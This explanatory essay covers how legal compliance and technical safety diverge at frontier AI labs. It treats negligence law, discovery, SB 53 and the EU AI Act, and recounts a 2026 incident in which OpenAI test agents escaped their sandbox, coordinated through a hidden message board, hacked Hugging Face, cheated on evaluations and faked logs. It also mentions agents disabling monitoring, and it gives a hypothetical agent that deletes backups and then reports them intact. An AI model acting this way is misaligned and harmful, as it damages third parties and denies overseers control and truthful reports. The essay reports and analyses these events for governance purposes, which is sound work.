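# When legal compliance and technical safety diverge in frontier AI development

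## What does it mean for legal compliance and technical safety to diverge?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before one of these companies releases a model, its lawyers assess whether the release is legal and its engineers assess whether the model is safe. They often reach the same conclusion, because a developer that tests carefully and fixes the problems it finds will usually also largely comply with the law. Sometimes they disagree, and someone in the company has to decide whose advice to follow.

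A developer complies with the law if it does what the rules require, and in practice it must also be able to show this with records an outsider will accept. Technical safety depends on how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be, regardless of the rules. A developer can therefore complete its paperwork for a model that is still dangerous, or break the law by missing a filing deadline for a harmless one.

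Some of the rules come from statutes written for frontier AI, mainly California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. The rest come from general law on negligence, consumer protection, privacy, crime and competition.

### Three forms of divergence

A developer can comply with the law and still release an unsafe model. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether its new model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. During testing, an engineer notices that the model sometimes switches off a customer's security checks when they slow down its work. The model passes the promised tests, and the developer publishes the results on time. It can then lawfully release the model, because no rule addresses the behaviour the engineer noticed.

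*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues from three past disasters that an AI lab could complete every safety process and still drift towards catastrophe. One is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying because they feared that seals in the booster rockets would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them through the proper channels, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. The cases were chosen from accidents that investigators had documented exhaustively, so they explain how such drift works but not how common it is.

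Conversely, good safety practice can make a company easier to sue. For example, a developer might voluntarily test whether its model can recite personal data from its training material. If it can, the test produces a file of real people's home addresses and a memo on how to extract them. The developer can now fix the leak, but it also holds evidence that could be used against it in a privacy lawsuit, which a rival that never ran the test does not. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks for this reason. They infer this from how negligence law works rather than from observing labs.

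Compliance and safety can also diverge when effort that could have reduced risk goes into proving compliance. In the two months before a release, a safety team of eight might spend six weeks fitting its results into two regulators' templates and cut the last round of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) from three weeks to four days. The compliance file would look better than last year's even though the model had received less scrutiny. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, calls this risk "accountability theatre".

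In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) give a reason to expect legal compliance and technical safety to diverge. The injuries an organisation has prevented are hard to measure, so evidence of safety activity takes the place of evidence of safety. They still see a use for the activity, because without it a company could not persuade its stakeholders to let it operate.

One example is the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230, which caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *The Nimrod Review*). The aircraft type had a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the document took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", and the people involved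 widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway. Haddon-Cave blames both incompetence and complacency for the safety case's failings, so this example does not prove that safety cases fail in general. Sujan et al. (2016) describe them as an accepted way of showing disciplined risk management in several industries, but also report the criticism that poor ones encourage box-ticking.

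### How a claim works

Much of the legal exposure in these examples comes from tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever wrongfully caused it. In the United States, it is mostly state law, and judges made most of it. The most common claim is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a plaintiff claiming negligence must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the plaintiff an injury the law recognises.

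We can apply this to a case from Van der Merwe and colleagues. Researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. Duty is easy to establish, because a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. Breach depends on whether a reasonable developer would have built better containment. To prove causation, the plaintiff has to show that the damage would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is direct enough to hold the company responsible, which mostly means that the company could have anticipated the damage. The harm is property damage. Courts would have been less willing to hear the claim if the worm had only cost some firms a week's revenue.

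Under California's standard jury instruction on product negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), jurors decide on breach by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of the precautions that would have reduced it, a comparison familiar to engineers. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in which omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For example, if a two-week delay would have cost $200,000 and removed a 1% chance of a $50 million loss, the developer should have waited, because the expected loss of $500,000 exceeds the cost of the delay.

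An engineer wants the true values of P and L, while a jury considers what the defendant "knew or should have known" about them. "Knew" refers to actual knowledge, meaning that somebody at the company had seen the problem. "Should have known" refers to constructive knowledge, which courts attribute to a company that would have found the problem if it had looked with reasonable care. Case law that the Judicial Council of California cites beside the instruction holds a manufacturer responsible for a life-threatening defect if the manufacturer skipped reasonable tests that could have revealed the defect. Ignorance is therefore a limited defence, although it is harder to determine how knowledge affects a lab's incentives.

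Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's place would have anticipated that sort of harm. A real danger that nobody could have anticipated may therefore lead to no liability. Foreseeability is harder to judge when outsiders misuse a system. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that warnings from AI experts, and from the developers themselves, make misuse easier to call foreseeable, so developers who are candid about the risks may increase their own exposure to liability. They also call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", since judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable when they really think liability would be unfair.

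Negligence law narrows the gap between lawful and safe. Unless a legislature has said otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for avoiding liability, so the developer in the security-checks example could lose in court even if it broke no statute. But courts award damages only after someone is hurt, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so damages are a poor deterrent against a catastrophe whose harm would exceed the company's assets.

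Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product has to pay for the injury it causes even if the plaintiff cannot show carelessness. The same rule applies to people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts have not settled whether either category covers frontier models. Judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and in 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues thought that most American courts would not treat software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. But in 2025 a federal judge let a wrongful death suit with a product liability claim go forward against Character.AI and Google, as AI Frontiers reports. The EU's 2024 product liability directive expressly counts software as a product.

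Strict liability reduces but doesn't eliminate a plaintiff's need for internal memos about who knew what. The commentary on failure to warn in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) quotes a strict-liability instruction limited to risks that were "known or knowable" to science.

### How records reach a courtroom

Suing also lets the plaintiff obtain the company's files through discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents. Rule 26 of the federal civil rules, which Elias, Muller and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers anything relevant that is not privileged, including chat messages and test logs, provided the request is proportional to the needs of the case. Documents do not have to be admissible as evidence to be obtainable in discovery, though a judge can restrict how a party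 reveals trade secrets or excuse it from revealing them.

A company must stop deleting potentially relevant material once it expects litigation, even if no lawsuit has been filed. This duty is known as a legal hold, and losing such material is called spoliation. If electronic records are lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced, the judge may order whatever is needed to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, or enter judgment against it.

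Attorney-client privilege keeps some communications out of discovery, but non-lawyers tend to overestimate how much it protects. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a drug company had learned that a foreign subsidiary was making questionable payments to officials, and its general counsel sent managers a questionnaire. After the company voluntarily reported the payments, the tax authority opened an investigation and demanded the questionnaires. The Court held that the managers' answers were privileged because they were given to help the company get legal advice. The underlying facts were not privileged, and the government could still question the same managers. Similarly, copying a lawyer into a bug report does not shield the facts about the bug from discovery.

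The U.S. Supreme Court also protected the lawyers' own interview notes, quoting an earlier warning that without this protection much of what lawyers write down "would remain unwritten". The same concern applies to engineers, whose everyday test notes aren't protected in this way.

*Upjohn* also shows one way a regulator differs from a private plaintiff, because the tax authority could demand documents by summons without first suing for damages. A regulator doesn't always have to wait for an injured person to come forward, either. It mainly seeks penalties and orders to change conduct, while a private plaintiff mainly seeks compensation. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI after agents the company was testing got onto the internet and attacked the AI-hosting platform Hugging Face. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable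 Relief*, the state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", which shows that public enforcement can also use the language of negligence. The two kinds of case can also support each other, because courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

### One finding, from message to exhibit

In a hypothetical case, a red-teamer is testing an agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, which will maintain customers' servers. She asks it 40 times to free up disk space. In three of the runs, it deletes backups it was told to leave alone, then reports that they are intact. She writes in the team's chat that the agent will wipe somebody's records and that they can't ship it.

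The message is excellent engineering communication because it is quick and blunt, and everyone who needs it sees it. To the company's lawyers, however, it is dated proof of actual knowledge that also contains a prediction. Attorney-client privilege does not protect it, because she was not asking for legal advice.

Her manager wants the real rate, so the team runs the task another 400 times and counts 31 deletions, nearly 8%. Engineers need that number to judge whether a fix works, but it also means the lawyers can no longer call the first result a fluke. One lawyer asks whether the team could discuss the rest by phone.

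A patch reduces the deletions to 2 in 400 test runs. At the release meeting, the red-teamer estimates that customers will run this task perhaps 200,000 times a month, so at half a percent she expects about 1,000 deletions a month. The lawyer notes that the company's published safety framework covers weapons and cyberattacks, that SB 53 doesn't require the company to report lost backups in a test, and that no required evaluation is outstanding. He suggests telling customers in the documentation that the agent may delete files, and the company ships the agent. The warning has legal value because a plaintiff who sues for failure to warn must prove that the warning was inadequate. But it doesn't defend against a claim that the design itself was negligent, and it will prevent accidents only among customers who read it and keep a second copy elsewhere.

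Four months later, a clinic loses its allergy records and their backups. A doctor prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, who nearly dies. The engineers want to retrain the model, retire the version that failed and let the old logs expire after 90 days, as the privacy policy promises. The lawyers now expect a suit and want nothing changed or deleted. The company can mostly solve this by storing the old version and its logs, as long as the legal hold reaches the automatic deletion job before its next run. The engineers and lawyers agree about protecting the other customers. If the investigation finds a further defect and the company leaves the old version running, plaintiffs can add a claim for failure to recall or retrofit, which has its own California jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025).

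The patient sues, his lawyers request the team's chat, and the message becomes Exhibit 14. It helps him show foreseeability, proves actual knowledge, and supports a claim for punitive damages, which courts reserve for egregious conduct. The company answers that the clinic should have kept another copy and the doctor should have asked about allergies. It also produces the 400 runs and the patch as evidence of care, which a jury might well accept if the same file didn't also contain the multiplication. Quite possibly no jury will see any of this, because most viable tort claims settle, and in a settlement Exhibit 14 only increases the amount the company pays.

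If the company had never run the test, the patient's lawyers would have had to argue constructive knowledge, with paid experts explaining what a reasonable developer would have looked for, which is slower and harder to prove. The company would also have released the agent unpatched, and at the original rate it would have made about 15,500 deletions a month over the same 200,000 tasks.

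## Can a developer obey the law and still be unsafe?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which led California to sue OpenAI, is a real example of this. Less than three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, a California official told legislators that SB 53 had not required the company to report the attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

To measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI ran them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. It switched off the filters that stop its public models from attacking computers, because a model that refuses to attack can't show what it is capable of. It relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the set included 198 tasks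 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up on a task, even when it looked impossible, and some looked for the answers elsewhere.

The warning signs began two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and then a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call responders advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board.

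By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did some. Mission Local, citing an outside investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

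Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried it out from start to finish. They did not know which model the system used, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

OpenAI didn't know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July it began shutting down the tests after an alert about unusual activity on its own research network. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken some of the same ones. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen agents where they shouldn't have been. It concedes that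 some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What California's law required

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

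1. Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

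A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

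OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was killed or injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The category for catastrophic harm comes closer to applying, because the act lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading control, but the damage to Hugging Face was far below the $1 billion threshold.

The remaining part of this category is deception. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents' conduct might count as deception, but that the agents might equally have used every means available without hiding anything. The outside investigation, published on 26 August, later found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as anything other than deceiving the people monitoring them.

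KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason why the law didn't apply, saying it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion appears only in the deception category and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's controls. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on an assigned target. Arnold and Llerena also conclude that the exclusion arguably doesn't apply.

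Under KQED's reading, a developer could exempt almost any misbehaviour by pointing to the test in which it happened. In defence of that reading, one could argue that a developer who removes a model's safeguards and rewards it for defeating security in a test is inviting it to defeat the developer's security too. The exclusion makes more sense for another test KQED describes, in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off environment and get in touch. The researcher had asked for the escape, although the model then went further and found a route to the wider internet.

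The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills raise the damage a model could do, but so do most improvements in capability, and a break-in with limited financial harm is far less serious than mass casualties. But OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. If this incident doesn't demonstrate increased risk, probably few events short of a disaster would.

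The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke before the evidence about faked logs came out.

A report would not have told the state much anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI voluntarily published far more. New York's law sets a tighter deadline, 72 hours from when a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident as California does, so the earlier deadline would have made no difference here.

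OpenAI may still have broken the law, because SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The incident still shows that a developer can lose control of its agents for days, have them break into another company, and probably owe the state no incident report.

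### Near misses and unreleased models

Three of SB 53's four categories depend on how much harm occurs, which is partly luck. The agents went to Hugging Face to find test answers. If they had looked for the answers on a hospital's network instead, they might have disrupted somebody's treatment, though the failure inside OpenAI would have been exactly the same. Suppose that one containment failure in 500 injures somebody. A regulator who hears only about injuries would, on average, receive the first report at the 500th failure, after 499 chances to learn about the problem before anyone was injured. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the public would already know about a disaster big enough to meet the higher thresholds.

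The law also regulates models less while they are still in the lab. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but the act's definition of deployment excludes internal use and access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The research model that led the attack was never going to be released, so it would not have needed a report. Yet testing can be more dangerous than deployment, because the models are newer and the safeguards are often off. After the incident, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software setup could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

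SB 53 partly covers internal use. The largest developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. But the act doesn't say how thorough these assessments have to be, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to send. This is the same perverse incentive as in the earlier example of the company that never tests for privacy leaks.

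Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Their systems also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two more incidents connected with OpenAI. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The second incident, in June, was a breach of an Australian government health portal.

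These are only the incidents that became public. As of KQED's report in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures. The others may have disclosed none because they had better containment, worse monitoring or more cautious lawyers, but the public record doesn't show which.

### OpenAI's request and the state's response

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until after the governor signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The incidents it had in mind were "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not obviously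 cover the agents gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July, which is also a serious loss of control.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the objection that such rules would protect OpenAI from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that the cost of monitoring staff and technology would fall hardest on smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made much the same argument in 2025, when it opposed state requirements. The costs are real, since OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

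Still, the objection is weaker for this law than for most. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excludes most start-ups. The law also has a separate category for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and legislators could limit a monitoring duty to them. This would spare smaller frontier developers the expense but leave their models unmonitored, and a developer's low revenue doesn't make an escaped agent less dangerous.

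OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment had followed by early December 2026. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" like the one in a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In Executive Order N-9-26, he told officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control like this one. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out further plans for mandatory standards and oversight. At the start of December, before the legislature had passed new AI safety laws, he was planning another order to help agencies implement them faster (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed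 up new AI*).

### The European rules

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face incident to the European Union's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm. The incident must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticised it for this.

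The Institute for Law & AI thinks that only harm to property could plausibly apply to the attack on Hugging Face, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI signed go further than the act and treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Neither document binds a court or states outright that a breach counts when the model is the attacker, although one of their examples, a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, suggests that it does.

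A second difficulty is that the act mainly covers models on the EU market. The research model was not on the market, so it might not have triggered the reporting duty by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, probably brought the incident within the act, and a useful report then had to discuss both models. If the agents had all run on the unreleased model, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office. Europe's reporting duty is broader than California's, at least as the Commission reads it, but a company that reads it more narrowly could still leave a serious escape unreported.

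### The case for narrow rules

California deliberately chose a narrow law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. After the attack, the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that it is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

There is a good argument for not requiring developers to report every instance of misbehaviour in tests. Models misbehave in tests often, mostly in trivial ways, such as finding an answer on a public website instead of working it out. Suppose a developer makes a million test runs a month, and an agent steps outside its instructions in one of every thousand. A rule that covered all such behaviour would produce 1,000 reports a month from one company. Engineers would spend time writing reports instead of fixing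 the problem, and a small state office could easily overlook the one report that mattered.

This supports having a clear threshold, but SB 53's threshold for deception isn't clear. To apply it, a developer has to decide what counts as deceiving and then judge whether the event demonstrates a higher risk of catastrophe. Engineers can usually tell much more easily whether an agent broke into a computer outside its test environment. The Institute for Law & AI recommends requiring developers to report observable events of this kind whether or not they cause harm, including when a model carries out a cyberattack or gets around its developer's controls. Such a rule would be broader and easier to follow. The institute also wants developers to report near misses and anything else they consider material to public safety, which would bring back some of the vagueness.

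Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to reduce the reporting burden. A developer could send a brief notice while still containing an incident and a full report afterwards, and group less urgent events into periodic reports.

Defenders of narrow rules can also argue that general law still applies to conduct that SB 53 doesn't cover. A company that complies with a statute can still be negligent. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and California is suing. Federal computer crime law might apply too, but the Institute for Law & AI expects difficult questions about intent and corporate responsibility, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

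However, a lawsuit usually needs a victim who knows that something happened and can find out who did it. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do both, with skilled staff and detailed logs. It had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation by the time OpenAI got in touch on 20 July, so it might have identified the attacker without help. A small business might never have noticed the intrusion. If an agent escapes and harms nobody, there is no victim to bring a lawsuit, so general law gives regulators little chance to learn from near misses.

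### The dispute over "all lawful use"

A developer can also judge a lawful use unsafe. In early 2026, Anthropic was negotiating a contract with the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons partly on technical grounds, arguing that current models were too unreliable.

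The department held that the law, rather than a supplier's policy, should set the limits. This position has some merit, because elected officials answer for military decisions in a way that a software company does not, and commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it. But knowing that a use is legal does not help a commander predict how often the model will pick the wrong target.

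After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude suppliers for security reasons. It ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic accepts that the department may stop using Claude but objects to a label it associates with malicious actors.

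The courts have disagreed. Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism. Her case also involved a different procurement statute, which her court read as requiring a bad motive. In the separate case under the 2018 act, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the act covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's function, even without malice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, describing Anthropic's conduct as "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked.

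The Institute for Law & AI, which sides with Anthropic, warns that the majority's definition could apply to nearly any deliberate design choice. The act also requires an agency to find that the risk is significant and that the exclusion is necessary for national security, but the majority deferred to the department on both. While the ruling stands, a developer that openly refuses a lawful use on safety grounds risks losing business with the department and with its contractors on department work. Anthropic has asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case.

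## What happens legally when a lab discloses an incident?

When a lab publishes an account of an incident, anyone who later sues the lab can use the account as evidence. American courts normally exclude hearsay (out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert), but they let a party use its opponent's own statements. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Thirteen days later, 15 states quoted the announcement to OpenAI.

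### The letter from 15 states

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy, and asked the company to preserve 11 categories of material.

Some of the categories use OpenAI's own words. OpenAI's post had described an evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep everything about any such evaluation, past or present, and used the same phrase to specify which tests it should stop. They also quoted OpenAI's admission that models had used publicly exposed credentials on other services. A vaguer post would have given them less to quote, but it probably wouldn't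 have narrowed the request much. Another category covers every earlier occasion on which an OpenAI model got into a computer system without authorisation, and the states could have written it without details from the post.

Although the letter is not a court order, a company that expects litigation must preserve evidence. OpenAI could hardly argue that it didn't expect litigation after 15 attorneys general had warned of "spoliation sanctions if litigation were to ensue". The records the letter lists also include ordinary safety work, such as internal reviews of the attack and any concerns or recommendations about extra safeguards in testing. If an engineer asked for better monitoring in the spring, OpenAI must now keep the request, and a court could later order the company to hand it over.

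The states also told OpenAI to "immediately cease and desist" from these hacking evaluations until it showed that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. They didn't specify in the letter what OpenAI would have to show, or to whom. OpenAI's tests had harmed another company, so it was reasonable to ask OpenAI to fix the containment first. But developers run these evaluations to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. If OpenAI stopped testing but kept training, it would know less and less about what its models could do.

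In their letter, the states asked OpenAI only to keep records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests. They didn't ask it to publish or hand over anything, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for transparency.

OpenAI kept publishing despite the threat of litigation, at least at first. It released its technical report on 26 August. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for tracking and disclosing misalignment, meaning cases where models act in ways their developers did not intend. OpenAI released six reports with it, including one about an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", as Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

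### California's claims

A public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in late September, alleging that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. He served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, naming the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls.

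California Attorney General Bonta brings his first claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous, robust monitoring that its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

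The state also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with a right the public shares. Polluting a river is a typical example. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt or lost money, so it can argue from the danger alone. It says that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. A court will have to decide whether a badly contained software test counts as a public nuisance. If it does, the state can sue over near misses that no victim has noticed, as long as someone reports them to the state.

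California is seeking an injunction, an order to abate the nuisance, restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, the two defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each person who read a misleading assurance, a million readers would bring the total to $5 billion. The injunction may matter more than either sum because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

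SB 53 allows much larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, when one of the largest developers fails to follow its own safety framework. But the complaint's title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. The state is mainly using general law against conduct that its own emergency office believes SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report.

### How OpenAI's later reports became evidence

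Bonta's complaint also cites two reports that OpenAI published well after the attack, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

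These reports help the state most in seeking remedies. A plaintiff who wants an injunction generally has to show that the harm is likely to continue or recur, and OpenAI's discovery that its agents could switch off monitoring is good evidence of that. The state also uses the reports to argue that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, but they are weaker evidence for this because a discovery in October doesn't by itself prove that an assurance was misleading when OpenAI gave it in the spring.

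Safety researchers want labs to publish work like the research on supervision. The finding probably applies to other companies' models too, but OpenAI published it and now has to answer a complaint that cites it.

The state also faults OpenAI for revealing too little. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state can consistently rely on OpenAI's publications and call them inadequate, because a blog post can contain a damaging admission and still leave out most of what an investigator needs. But this leaves the company's lawyers with little reason to recommend publishing more.

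### Has California singled OpenAI out?

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and cited its technical reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework.

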